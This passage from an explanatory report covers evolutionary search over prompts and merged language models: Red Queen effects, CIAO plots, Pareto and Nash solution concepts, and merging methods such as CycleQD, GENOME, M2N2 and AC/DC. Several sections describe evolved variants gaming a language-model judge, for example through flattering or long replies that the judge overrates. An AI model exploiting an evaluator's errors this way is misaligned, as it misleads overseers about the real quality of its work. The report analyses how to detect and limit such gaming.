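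Anchors don't have to be perfect. *JURY-RL* (2026) rewards answers to mathematics problems only when a formal proof supports them. Its procedure for translating and proving answers was wrong about 15.5% of those it accepted. Training still improved steadily, while two methods that rewarded the model's own confidence collapsed.

Which examples have labels also matters. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) greatly reduced collapse by labeling questions where the model's majority answer was wrong. Selecting those questions requires knowing the correct answers in advance, so the result shows how much well-chosen labels could help, but not how to choose them. For the letter-answering company, the most useful letters to label would be those where the judges agree about the reply but a person might disagree with them, such as when a polite reply leaves out the deadline.

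A judge can also overfit a small set of human labels, just as a prompt can overfit a test set. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a small set of examples, but agreement on the full set was 51.9%.

Short trials may also be falsely reassuring. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that models trained on their own answers were more likely to collapse when the training set was larger. An anchor that works in a pilot with a few hundred problems may therefore be too weak for the full run.

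The evidence supports including some externally verified examples, both good and bad, throughout training, and including more of them when the judge's errors reward behaviour that damages the work. In the one experiment that varied the frequency, preventing the worst failures required correct verdicts in half of all training steps. The company would also need a separate held-out set to check whether its anchor is working.

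## Measuring progress when the evaluator or the opponents change

Designers usually track a run by plotting the population's fitness over time. With a fixed evaluator, a rising curve at least means that later variants score higher on the same test. If the judge, the test letters or the rival prompts change, each point comes from a different test, so the curve alone can't show whether the variants have improved.

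Suppose the company evolves its test letters along with its prompts. For three possible runs, the table shows the percentage of letters that the best prompt answers correctly early in the run and late in the run.

| What happened | Early prompt, early letters | Late prompt, early letters | Late prompt, late letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | 60 | 85 | 85 |
| Easier letters | 60 | 60 | 85 |
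| Better prompts, harder letters | 60 | 85 | 60 |

The fitness curve contains only the first and last columns. It rises by 25 points in each of the first two runs, although the prompts improved in only one of them. A judge that became more lenient would produce the same false rise as easier letters. In the third run, the curve is flat because the prompts and the letters improved together.

When two populations evolve against each other, both can improve without their fitness showing it, because each is scored against the other. This is known as the *Red Queen effect*. The biologist Leigh Van Valen took the name in 1973 from a Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. He had found that groups of species went extinct at a constant rate, as if adapting brought no lasting advantage, and proposed that each species' rivals were adapting too. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey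 Miller applied the idea to simulated pursuers and evaders in 1995. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of this relative fitness "effectively meaningless". The graphs can't distinguish progress from cycling or drift, but the description is slightly too strong, since a whole population scoring zero does reveal a loss of gradient.

### Three kinds of progress

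Matching a new variant against its ancestor doesn't settle which is better. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, imagines a variant A that beats every opponent except Z, while Z loses to everyone except A. Z wins their match, but hardly anyone would prefer it. A fair comparison therefore looks at how both variants do against the same set of opponents, and the choice of set gives three meanings of progress:

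- *Local progress*: the new variant does better than its ancestor against current opponents.
- *Historical progress*: it does better against all the opponents met so far.
- *Global progress*: it does better against all possible opponents, including those the run has never produced.

Suppose there are only 100 possible letters, and the run has used 40 of them, including the ten it uses now. The table shows how many letters an ancestor and two possible successors answer correctly.

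| Prompt | Current letters (10) | Letters met so far (40) | All possible letters (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 5 | 29 | 71 |
| Successor 1 | 8 | 23 | 59 |
| Successor 2 | 8 | 35 | 65 |

Successor 1 makes local but not historical progress, because it has specialised in the current letters. Successor 2 does make historical progress, but not global progress. In a real run, nobody can fill in the last column.

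Selection directly produces only local progress, meaning improvement against current opponents. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon describe two populations of simulated creatures that competed to be closest to a cube. At generation 110, one population had a champion that could beat every opposing champion sampled from the entire run. Selection soon replaced it with a creature that did even better against the current opponent. The other population then found a counter-strategy that beat the new creature but would have lost to the discarded champion.

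A hall of fame keeps old opponents in the tests, so selection rewards historical progress, but this doesn't guarantee global progress. Miconi cites a 1998 experiment in which Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predators and prey with and without a hall of fame. The hall of fame made later individuals more reliable at beating their ancestors' opponents, yet in some conditions they lost to individuals evolved without it. Nolfi and Floreano attributed this to permanent opponents making the challenges less varied. If a hall of fame gains one member per generation, the newest member makes up only 1% of it by generation 100.

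Simione and Nolfi (2019) concluded that competitive coevolution experiments had not yet shown long-term global progress, and that most had ended in cycles. Their conclusion fits contests between agents better than problems with an exact measure of quality, such as Hillis's sorting networks. The Core War experiments have since provided some evidence of global progress, measured against human-written opponents from outside the run.

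### Which variants count as the answer

Even complete results against every opponent don't determine a winner until someone decides how to combine them. Sevan Ficici calls this decision a *solution concept*, a rule that divides all possible variants into solutions and non-solutions. For example, four prompts might have the following percentages of correct replies.

| Prompt | Refund letters | Repair letters | Average |
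|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 47.5 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 35 |

A has the highest average score if the two kinds of letter are equally common, but B does if refund letters make up less than 40% of the mail.

The **Pareto front** is the set of variants that no other variant dominates. One variant dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. A, B and C are on the front. D isn't, because A equals it on repairs and beats it on refunds.

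A **Nash equilibrium** can be a mixture of prompts. If the company answers each letter with A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, it gets 54% right on both kinds of letter, since 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 and 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 70 both equal 54. An adversary who chose the letters couldn't lower that result. No single prompt can guarantee more than C's 45%.

The highest average score on a realistic mix of letters is the natural criterion for a prompt that serves ordinary customers, who aren't trying to defeat it. The equilibrium makes more sense for a prompt that has to withstand deliberate attacks. The Pareto front avoids weighing one kind of letter against another, but it can be too large to be useful. Miconi reports that in some experiments by Ficici and Jordan Pollack, the front contained over 75% of all the variants explored. A poor variant can also stay on the front by exploiting one weakness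 that no other variant exploits. With a language-model judge, a single reply that the judge wrongly passes could be enough to keep it there.

An algorithm has a solution concept, meaning the set of variants it can settle on, whether or not its designer chose one. The entry *Solution Concept* in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning (2010) therefore recommends checking that those variants are the ones the designer wanted.

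### Archives that never go backwards

An archive improves *monotonically* if every change in the solution it reports is an improvement, so it never has to return to a solution it replaced. *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution* (Ficici, 2005) finds that, even for an algorithm that remembers everything it has found, monotonic improvement depends on the solution concept. The conventional concept, the highest average score, does not guarantee it.

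To see why, suppose the run finds four letters, one at a time, and on each letter prompts A and B get the scores that the table above lists for that kind of letter.

| Newest letter | A's average so far | B's average so far | Reported best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 90 | 30 | A |
| Repair | 60 | 50 | A |
| Repair | 50 | 56.7 | B |
| Refund | 60 | 50 | A |

The archive has discarded nothing, yet it replaces A with B and then B with A. Unless the two prompts are equally good on the full range of letters, one of those changes was a mistake. The Nash equilibrium goes from A alone after the first letter to the 40/60 mixture after the second, then stays there as more letters of the same two kinds are added.

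Ficici proved that the Nash equilibrium is monotonic in general. Miconi adds that the Pareto front is also monotonic under certain conditions, but explains that the guarantee requires the algorithm to keep everything it finds and compare new variants against all past opponents, which soon becomes impractical. Even then, the current solution isn't necessarily the best one found so far, because later evidence may favour an older variant.

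Some practical archives provide a weaker guarantee under the same name. Edwin de Jong's MaxSolve keeps the variants that pass the most tests and improves monotonically on the tests seen so far, but it may throw away a variant that would have passed more of the unseen tests. De Jong replies that a long enough search will find such a variant again and then keep it. Miconi accepts this but considers it of little practical use, since the search may first have to cover much of the space of possible opponents.

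An archive can save space by dropping tests that measure the same skill. In *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, Jaśkowski and Krawiec arrange tests on scales of increasing difficulty, so that a variant passes every test up to its place on a scale and fails every harder one. For a small version of Nim, four of the nine distinct tests, placed on two scales, are enough to preserve every dominance relation between the players. Their archive outperformed two older ones on a class of artificial problems. A language-model judge's verdicts would rarely fit such scales, because one wrong verdict on an easy letter can make a variant fail that test while passing harder ones.

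All these archives also depend on recorded results staying valid. If the company retrains its judge, it has to use the new version to judge the stored replies again before comparing them with new ones, because the old verdicts came from a different evaluator.

### Replaying champions against their predecessors

Cliff and Miller proposed a way to check for progress after a run has ended. The best member of each generation in one population plays the best member of the same generation, and of every earlier one, in the other population. A *CIAO plot* ("current individual versus ancestral opponents") shows the results as a triangular grid, with each cell shaded by the size of the win. Steady progress should appear as a smooth change in shade, because the oldest opponents are the easiest to beat. If the populations cycle regularly, the plot should show diagonal bands, because each generation's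 best member alternately beats and loses to opponents from further and further back.

A *master tournament*, introduced by Nolfi and Floreano, plays each generation's champion against the opposing champions from every generation. For 25 generations that takes 625 matches, compared with 325 for a CIAO plot, which leaves out later opponents. Miconi and Channon used only every tenth champion from 500 generations, which cut the matches from 250,000 to 2,500 and still showed the long-term trends.

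Real plots are harder to read than the ideal ones. Of the 22 published examples that Cartlidge and Bullock found, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular patchwork that they call tartan, but none had regular bands. Other researchers had sometimes taken tartan plots as evidence of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock tested that interpretation with three versions of rock-paper-scissors, each run for 256 generations.

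In one version, a player was three probabilities, one for each move. The populations cycled regularly, and the plot showed diagonal bands. In another, players were small programs that responded to their opponent's moves. Mutations tended to change behaviour either drastically or not at all, so the populations cycled irregularly and the plot showed a tartan pattern. The last version used the same programs but chose parents at random. It had no selection and therefore no true cycling, but its plot also showed a tartan pattern.

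A record of the strategies themselves distinguished the two tartan cases. Under selection, whenever one population's best player favoured Rock, the other's went on to favour Paper. Under random choice, the same events came in no particular order. Cartlidge and Bullock showed one representative run per version and didn't try to measure differences between the plots, so a statistical test might still find a difference between them. But a designer who sees a tartan plot needs other evidence, such as a neutral control, before concluding that the populations are cycling.

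Replays within one run also don't show how well a champion would do against opponents from other runs. Miconi and Channon compare such replays to testing a program on its own training data. They tested champions from two runs against each other's populations. Several champions from one population had beaten every sampled opponent in their own run, but only two of these also beat nearly all of the 150 champions in the wider comparison, and the others did much worse.

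Opponents from other runs are a better sample of unknown opponents, but still a biased one if every run used the same algorithm. Fixed opponents written by people are an alternative. Casas describes a study that added hand-written poker strategies to the evolving opponents. The hand-written strategies weren't especially good, but they never changed, so results against them could be compared across generations.

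### Re-scoring saved generations of a language-model run

The same methods could also be used to check a population of prompts, although the experiments above involved games and simulated creatures, not language models. The company would save the top-scoring prompt from every generation, along with a few chosen at random, because the judge picked the top scorer and its score is partly luck. It would then run all the saved prompts on the same letters and have the same evaluators grade the replies. The test should include letters from early and late in the run, and some the run never used.

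It is useful to have grades from one frozen version of the run's own judge, from an unrelated second judge, and from people. Suppose fitness rose by 25 percentage points during the run. The table shows four ways the grades could have changed between the first generation and the last.

| Frozen judge | Second judge | People | Likely reason for the rise in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +18 | +17 | Better prompts |
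| 0 | 0 | 0 | A more lenient judge or easier letters |
| +20 | +2 | 0 | Prompts that exploit the first judge's own errors |
| +20 | +15 | 0 | Prompts that exploit errors both judges share |

If fitness stayed flat while all three sets of grades rose, the prompts probably improved but faced harder letters or a stricter judge, which is known as the Red Queen effect.

Freezing the judge keeps the standard constant, but a frozen judge can't detect when prompts exploit its errors, and it may no longer be able to tell the latest prompts apart. If the judge learned during the run, the company should grade everything with both the first and last versions of the judge. If scores rise under only one version, the apparent progress depends on which standard the company trusts.

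A second judge can't reveal errors it shares with the first, such as those that let wrong answers persuade both models in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Replaying late prompts against early ones won't reveal the judge's errors either if the same judge decides the matches. Comparing separate runs can also miss them, because all the runs may have converged on the same way to exploit the judge.

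People can miss errors too. A reader who doesn't know the refund rules may prefer a confident reply with the wrong deadline, so graders need the relevant facts as well as the replies. Their standards can also shift during a long grading session, which is a reason to mix the generations in random order and hide which is which. Confirming a small improvement takes many comparisons, about 400 if graders prefer the late replies 55% of the time.

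## Evolutionary model merging and what its results show

Experiments on evolutionary model merging are useful for checking whether progress survives re-scoring, because they tested the winners on questions that selection hadn't used. Merging builds a new model from the weights or layers of existing ones, without further training. The existing models usually started from the same base model and were each fine-tuned, or trained further, for a different task.

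### Adding up task vectors

Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights gives a *task vector*, τ, which lists how much fine-tuning changed each weight. Merging adds a weighted sum of task vectors to the base:

θ_new = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Suppose the letter-answering company has one model fine-tuned for a friendly tone and another for refund rules. The table shows the merge for three of their weights, with λ₁ = 0.5 for the tone model and λ₂ = 1 for the refund model.

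| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Tone task vector | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Refund task vector | 0 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Merged model | 1.2 | 1.7 | −0.2 |

A real model has billions of weights, but the same two λs apply to all of them, so evolution adjusts only two numbers.

The two task vectors change the third weight in opposite directions, and many such conflicts can ruin a merge. The TIES method resets the smallest changes to zero, picks the dominant direction for each weight and averages only the changes that agree with it. DARE, another method, deletes a randomly chosen fraction p of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to compensate.

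Merging can also stack layers from different models without changing their weights, so that text passes through some layers of one model and then some of another.

### Why merging suits evolution

Changing a λ produces a new variant with only a few additions per weight, whereas fine-tuning a new model takes many rounds of training, so nearly all the computing goes into scoring the variants. The first search described below tried 1,000 merges on 1,069 questions, which required generating more than a million answers. *Model Merging* (2026) and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) both identify evaluation as the step that takes the most computing.

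*MERGE³* (2025) reduces the compute needed to evaluate merges by testing each one on fewer questions and estimating its score on the full set from the difficulty of those questions. Using fewer questions also makes overfitting more likely.

### A Japanese model that can do mathematics

Akiba, Shing and colleagues merged a Japanese model with two English mathematics models in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). All three had seven billion parameters and were built on Mistral-7B. The evolutionary search set two numbers for each model, six in all: its mixing weight and the share of its changes from the base model to keep. The algorithm, CMA-ES, draws candidate settings from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the ones that score well.

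Fitness was the share of 1,069 school mathematics problems, translated into Japanese, that a merge answered correctly. The final test used 250 different problems.

| Model | Correct on the 250 test problems |
|---|---|
| Best source model | 30.0% |
| The same kind of merge with standard settings | 35.2% |
| Best source model after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| Evolved merge | 52.0% |

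The last figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the 22-point improvement is not due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the search, because standard settings gained only 5 points.

The gain reflects skill in Japanese as well as in mathematics. An answer counted only if its reasoning was in Japanese, and the English models often reasoned in English. WizardMath, one of the two, scored 18.4% on this test but 83.2% on the English benchmark the problems came from. Much of the merge's success may therefore come from understanding Japanese questions and answering them in Japanese, which is still what the designers wanted.

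The merge also improved on tasks it was not selected for. It averaged 70.5 on nine Japanese benchmarks, compared with 66.1 for the Japanese source model. One of the nine was the mathematics test itself. Without it, the averages are 73.1 and 70.6, so the merge still improved on the other eight, but by less.

Akiba and colleagues also evolved a stack of layers. The search set 192 switches, each of which included or skipped a layer, and scaling factors for the signals passing between layers. Stacking alone reached 36.4%. Stacking layers from the evolved merge and the Japanese model reached 55.2%, but with only 250 problems, this is too close to the evolved merge's 52.0% to show a benefit.

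### CycleQD and GENOME

A designer who wants to combine several skills in one model has to decide how much each skill counts. *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that avoids fixing these weights in advance. It starts with three experts in coding, operating-system commands and database queries, all fine-tuned from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. CycleQD keeps one MAP-Elites archive per skill. In the coding archive, the coding score is the fitness and the other two scores are the behaviour descriptor, which places each model in one of 225 cells. Parents are drawn from each archive in turn, and every new merge competes for a place in all three. After 1,200 generations, the system merges the best model from each archive into the final model.

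Models were scored on unit tests and task success, with half of each dataset used for selection and half for the final test. CycleQD averaged 52.4% on the test halves, compared with 47.0% for a model fine-tuned on all three skills at once. The next best method, another evolutionary one called NSGA-II, reached 51.6%. CycleQD was 6.2 points better than NSGA-II at operating-system tasks and 4.2 points worse at database queries, so the two methods differed mainly in how they balanced the skills.

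GENOME, by contrast, usually adapts a population to one task at a time. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) began with ten experts based on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They evolved only the experts' LoRA weights, a small set of weights added to a fixed base model and trained during fine-tuning. In each of ten rounds, the system merged parents in proportion to their fitness and added small random changes to some of the results. It measured fitness on 200 validation questions, and the test sets usually had about 1,000 different questions.

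GENOME outperformed the best original expert on all 12 benchmarks. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, for example, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 49.3%. The gain extended beyond the questions used for selection. When the population evolved on 200 problems from a different mathematics benchmark, GSM8K accuracy still rose to 46.3%, about two thirds of the earlier gain.

An extended version, GENOME+, raised the score on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, from 30.4 to 47.1, partly by combining the answers of the three best models. With a single model answering, it scored 37.0, so more than half of the gain came from combining answers.

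The published pseudocode may not keep selection and test data separate. Its last step scores the whole final population on the test set and then updates the best individual. If the experiments followed it literally, the test set influenced the choice of reported model. With ten equally good models and 1,000 questions, picking the top scorer would raise the reported score by up to about 2.4 points. That is too little to explain the gain on GSM8K but more than the gain on several other benchmarks.

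### M2N2: moving boundaries and shared credit

The methods above apply each mixing weight to a block of weights chosen by the designer, such as a layer or a whole model. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes M2N2, a system that evolves the boundaries between blocks. It merges two models at a time, using a randomly drawn mixing ratio and split point. If the ratio is 80% and the split point comes 30% of the way through the weights, the first 30% of the new model is 80% parent A and 20% parent B, and the rest is 20% parent A and 80% parent B. When the new model becomes a parent, the next merge adds another split point, so the pattern can become more complex over the generations.

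M2N2 protects variety through *fitness sharing*, in which variants that pass the same item divide the credit for it. For items marked pass or fail, the fitness of model i is

fᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ / zⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if model i passes item j and 0 if it fails, and zⱼ is the number of models in the population that pass item j. Suppose three near-identical models all pass letters 1, 2 and 3, while a fourth passes only letters 4 and 5. The first three get a third of a point per letter, or 1 point each, and the fourth gets 2. It ranks first despite passing fewer letters, because it has skills the others lack. No one has to choose behaviour descriptors, though a model that passes an item only through a marking error also gets full credit if no other model passes it.

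M2N2 picks the first parent by fitness and favours a second that passes items the first fails. Abrantes and colleagues call this preference "attraction".

The merge combined WizardMath with AgentEvol, a model trained to act in simulated environments such as an online shop. Selection used GSM8K's training questions and 100 shopping tasks, and the test used separate ones. The evolved rows in the table are averages over three runs of 1,000 evaluations each.

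| Method | Mathematics | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| CMA-ES with one mixing weight per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

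M2N2 produced the best compromise, but the merged model lost nearly half of WizardMath's math ability. Sending each question to the right specialist would have averaged 81.6, but would have required keeping two models.

The ordinary genetic algorithm has no fitness sharing, and its archive collapsed onto a single solution. It scored three points lower than M2N2 run without attraction, and this comparison is the closest the experiment comes to isolating the effect of sharing. Abrantes and colleagues attribute CMA-ES's poor result to fixed layer boundaries, but M2N2 still reached 61.2 without its split points, so something else must explain most of the gap between the two methods.

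### AC/DC: merging models while the tasks change

All these systems select on a fixed set of questions, which can saturate. AC/DC, which Dai and colleagues presented in April 2026, changes the tasks along with the models. It begins with three models fine-tuned from one base, usually a general one, a coding one and a mathematical one. Each of the 50 generations has four steps:

1. Merge parents drawn from the 16 current models, with occasional mutations, to make eight new models.
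2. Test the new models on 250 current tasks and record which ones each model passes.
3. Have a judge read samples of each model's answers, and discard models that write gibberish.
4. Keep the fittest model, then fill the remaining places with models that pass tasks the fitter ones fail.

In the fourth step, the system compares each model with every fitter one and calculates the share of tasks that the model passes and the fitter one fails, giving more weight to difficult tasks. The model's score is the average of its three lowest shares, so a near-copy of a fitter model scores close to zero.

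AC/DC changes the tasks every few generations. A language model with 72 billion parameters takes an existing task and writes a harder, easier or entirely new one, depending on how many models in the population pass the existing task. Each task consists of a question, an answer and a Python function that scores replies. The model that writes a task also has to attempt it, and a judge rejects tasks that are too similar to old ones. If no model in the population can solve a new task, AC/DC restores the task it was based on.

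AC/DC has two minimal criteria. One removes unsolved tasks, which protects against loss of gradient. The other is a gibberish filter that relies on a language model's opinion, but a model that has passed it gets no further benefit from the judge's approval. AC/DC also avoids one route to a mediocre stable state, because the task writer stays fixed and earns no fitness. Selection therefore can't push it toward questions that suit the models.

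At the end, AC/DC picks the three or eight saved models that together solve the most of its own tasks. Dai and colleagues measured each group's *coverage* on outside benchmarks, which is the percentage of questions that at least one member answers correctly. With eight models based on Qwen2, AC/DC covered 69.0%. Dominated novelty search, which uses the same diversity method but keeps the tasks fixed, covered 66.5%, and CycleQD covered 65.4%.

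That comparison doesn't isolate the value of changing the tasks. The two other methods evolved on 200 fixed questions, half of them from benchmarks that were not in the final test, while AC/DC generated over 1,000 tasks. Only AC/DC chose its final eight models for coverage. Picking eight of its saved models at random instead lowered coverage by an average of 2.5 points across four model families, a drop as large as AC/DC's lead over dominated novelty search.

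The next table shows how many points of coverage AC/DC lost without each component.

| Component removed | Loss with three models | Loss with eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity selection | 2.46 | 1.18 |
| Gibberish filter | 2.39 | 0.88 |
| Mutation | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Check that tasks are new | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| All four | 2.36 | 7.02 |

(The paper's main text reverses the first two rows.) With eight models, the loss from removing every component was nearly twice the sum of the separate losses, which suggests that the components can partly substitute for one another. The individual losses are small compared with the effect of a seemingly minor choice in another experiment, where leaving out one of the four initial tasks raised coverage by 1.9 points with three models and 1.4 with eight.

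In a test with Qwen2.5 models, evolving the tasks rather than keeping them fixed added 3.62 points with eight models but only 0.11 with three. It is unclear how long the fixed-task run lasted. Dai and colleagues describe using the population at generation 5, before its tasks had changed, as the fixed-task run. If the 3.62-point gain was measured against that population, it includes the benefit of 45 more generations of merging.

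### When any one of eight answers counts

Coverage rises with the number of attempts even if none of the models improves. Eight random guesses at a four-option question include the correct answer 90% of the time. Dai and colleagues therefore removed the options from their multiple-choice benchmarks and had a judge compare each free-form answer with the correct one.

This makes guessing harder, but the judge's errors can inflate coverage. If the judge has a 5% chance of accepting any wrong answer, independently of the others, then when eight models all answer a question wrongly, it has a 34% chance of accepting at least one of their answers. The judge had the correct answers, so its error rate may have been much lower, but any wrong answers it accepted would still raise coverage more than a single model's score.

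In a fair comparison, the rival gets the same number of attempts. The table shows AC/DC's lead in percentage points with eight models. The first three columns show coverage. For the last two, a judge or reward model picked one answer from each group.

| Model family | Coverage: large model, one attempt | Coverage: general model, eight attempts | Coverage: three starting models, eight attempts in all | One answer: large model | One answer: general model, eight attempts |
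|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | +8.8 | −1.0 | −2.7 | −2.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +9.8 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | +9.5 | +1.5 | −0.8 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | +12.7 | +7.0 | +6.7 | +4.9 | +7.9 |

AC/DC's large lead in the first column comes mostly from having eight attempts to the large model's one. Sampling the three starting models eight times covered more than AC/DC in three of the four families, although for Qwen3 that result depends entirely on one coding benchmark. When the group had to give a single answer, AC/DC's advantage over the large model shrank in every family and reversed in two. Some of this loss comes from the method that picks the answer, and a better method would recover more of the group's knowledge.

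The DeepSeek result is much stronger. DeepSeek's general model was poor at mathematics and coding, so the specialists had more to add. In a fifth family, Llama 3, the merged models covered fewer questions (61.4%) than eight attempts by the general model (65.5%). Dai and colleagues attribute this to starting models that merge badly, and they leave the family out of their main averages.

The scoring also favoured short answers. During evolution, AC/DC cut off every answer at 512 tokens, so a model that needed more failed the task. In the final test, the four judged benchmarks allowed only 256 tokens, while the other four, which cover mathematics and coding, usually allowed 2,048. When Dai and colleagues shortened that limit too, AC/DC's lead in coverage over the large models grew by an average of 5.7 points on those benchmarks. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the large Qwen2.5 model's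 score fell from 82.0% to 28.3%, while the coverage of the eight merged models fell from 88.2% to 53.8%.

Selection partly rewarded a side effect of the rules, as it did in the market that charged for tokens, and the size of the improvement depends on whether the final test has the same rules. Short, correct answers may still be what a user wants.

### Do few mixing weights prevent overfitting?

A merge with six adjustable numbers has little room to store information about particular test questions. The bound from Gallego's analysis shows how much this helps. Suppose each of the six numbers can take 100 values, which allows 10¹² possible merges. The search can't produce anything outside this list, however long it runs. With 1,069 questions and a 5% risk of error, no merge on the list is overrated by more than

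√((ln 10¹² + ln 20) / (2 × 1,069)) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points. If the bound instead counted the information in 1,000 exact scores, it would guarantee nothing. With one mixing weight for each of 32 layers, the margin rises to about 27 points. These are worst cases, and the actual inflation is probably much smaller.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether a smaller search space works better. Akiba and colleagues gave different groups of layers their own settings and saw no notable improvement, which they attribute to too little data. In CycleQD, adding unrestricted random noise to the weights reduced the average test score from 49.4% to 48.5%, while restricting the changes to the main directions in which fine-tuning had already moved the weights raised it to 51.7%. Kuroki and colleagues conclude that unrestricted noise causes overfitting, but the test score alone can't establish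 this, since noise that damages a model in other ways would lower it too.

Random changes helped in GENOME, where removing them lowered GENOME+ scores by 3% to 7% on three benchmarks. These changes were tiny and affected only the LoRA weights, so the two results don't contradict each other. In M2N2, letting split points move improved the test average by 2.3 points.

A small search space can also stop progress too early. Without mutation, repeatedly merging whole task vectors can only recombine the original ones, and the models grow more alike. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) uses the similarity between models to predict when merging will stagnate and to choose less closely related parents.

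Having few mixing weights also doesn't help if a source model has already seen the questions. Akiba and colleagues first considered selecting on GSM8K's training problems, but found that these problems couldn't be used to evaluate merges accurately because the mathematics models had trained on them. A merge weighted towards such a model gets credit for remembered answers, and a single λ is enough to weight it that way. M2N2 selected on the same problems, with WizardMath as one of its parents. Its test scores remain valid because they came from separate problems, but inflated mathematics scores may have guided the search.

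### Merging against a judge

The same weakness applies to judge exploitation. Suppose the company's tone model writes long, flattering replies, and the judge overrates them. One of the task vectors already contains this trait, so evolution doesn't have to discover it. Raising λ₁ from 0.5 to 1 could make every reply more flattering. A small search space therefore limits how much a population can learn about individual test questions, but it offers little protection against a judge's bias that a source model already satisfies.

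Published results give little evidence of how often this happens, because selection mostly relied on known answers, unit tests or success in a simulated environment. *EvoGM* (2026), which trains a separate model to propose promising mixing weights, likewise selects by validation performance. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* warns, however, that a single fitness score doesn't capture the loss of instruction-following that often accompanies gains in specialist knowledge. This loss is a correlated response, like those in the market experiment.

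There are two partial exceptions, both in AC/DC. Some of its Python scoring functions call a language-model judge. For example, one task asks for an explanation of a logical fallacy and a sound counter-argument, and the judge assesses both. Three human reviewers also checked 47 of the generated tasks and rated 97.8% as correct, but they did not assess the evolved models' answers.

The other is an experiment in which M2N2 merged image generators. Fitness was the similarity between a generated image and a real photograph of the described scene, as measured by CLIP, a trained model. On 10,000 new images, the merged model scored 84.85%, compared with 83.97% for the best source model. A second measure, which wasn't used in selection, compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. It fell from 18.2 to 13.2. This is evidence that selection didn't exploit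 errors particular to CLIP, but it could still have exploited errors that both measures share, and people did not rate the test images.

A literature search found no long run of evolutionary merging in which a language-model judge supplied the fitness scores and people later re-scored the results. Such a run would be affordable, because testing 1,000 merges on 100 letters each would take 100,000 calls to the judge, and people would need to compare only a few hundred replies from the first and last generations.

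## Does keeping a population diverse reduce gaming?

CycleQD, M2N2 and AC/DC all protect variety in their populations, mainly so that they can combine different skills. Variety might also protect against gaming, because a trick that spreads through one type of variant may not reach the others. The argument has four premises:

1. Gaming does most harm when one exploit takes over the whole population.
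2. An exploit takes over more slowly when variants compete only with others of the same type.
3. The judge has no part in deciding which type a variant belongs to.
4. Someone other than the judge makes the final choice.

The evidence only partly supports the first two. Some language-model systems break the third, and the fourth can help just as much without any diversity.

### What an archive does to the judge's errors

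Suppose a score s is quality q plus error e, where q and e are independent and each has a variance of 1. An ordinary search that tries 10,000 variants keeps only the top scorer. A MAP-Elites archive divides the same variants into 100 cells of 100 and keeps the top scorer in each.

The best of 100 variants has an expected error of 1.77, as in the earlier example with one judge. The highest of 10,000 normal draws is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected error for the ordinary search rises to 3.85 × √2 / 2 = 2.72.

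| Variant | Quality | Error | Error with a shared bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer of all 10,000 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 4.72 |
| Average elite in the archive | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.77 |
| Top scorer in the archive | 2.72 | 2.72 | 4.72 |
| Accurate graders' choice from the 100 elites | 3.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Accurate graders' choice from the 100 top scorers of any type | 3.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The average elite has less error than the overall winner, but its quality is also lower, and error still makes up half its score. Error and quality are both lower only because the archive selected less strongly. If the user takes the archive's top scorer, the error is 2.72 again, because that is the same variant the ordinary search would have chosen.

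Accurate graders make a much bigger difference. When they choose from the elites, quality rises to about 3.7 and error falls to about 0.4. But they do equally well when choosing from the 100 top scorers of any type, so the improvement comes from the second grading, not from diversity.

The last column adds a bias that all the cells share. Suppose the judge gives two extra points for long replies, and prompts of every type have come to include an instruction to write them. Every error in the table then rises by 2. Comparing cells won't reveal the bias, because it raises every elite's score equally.

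These variants are drawn independently, so an exploit can't spread among them by copying. Any protection from diversity itself would have to come from slowing that spread.

### How quickly an exploit spreads

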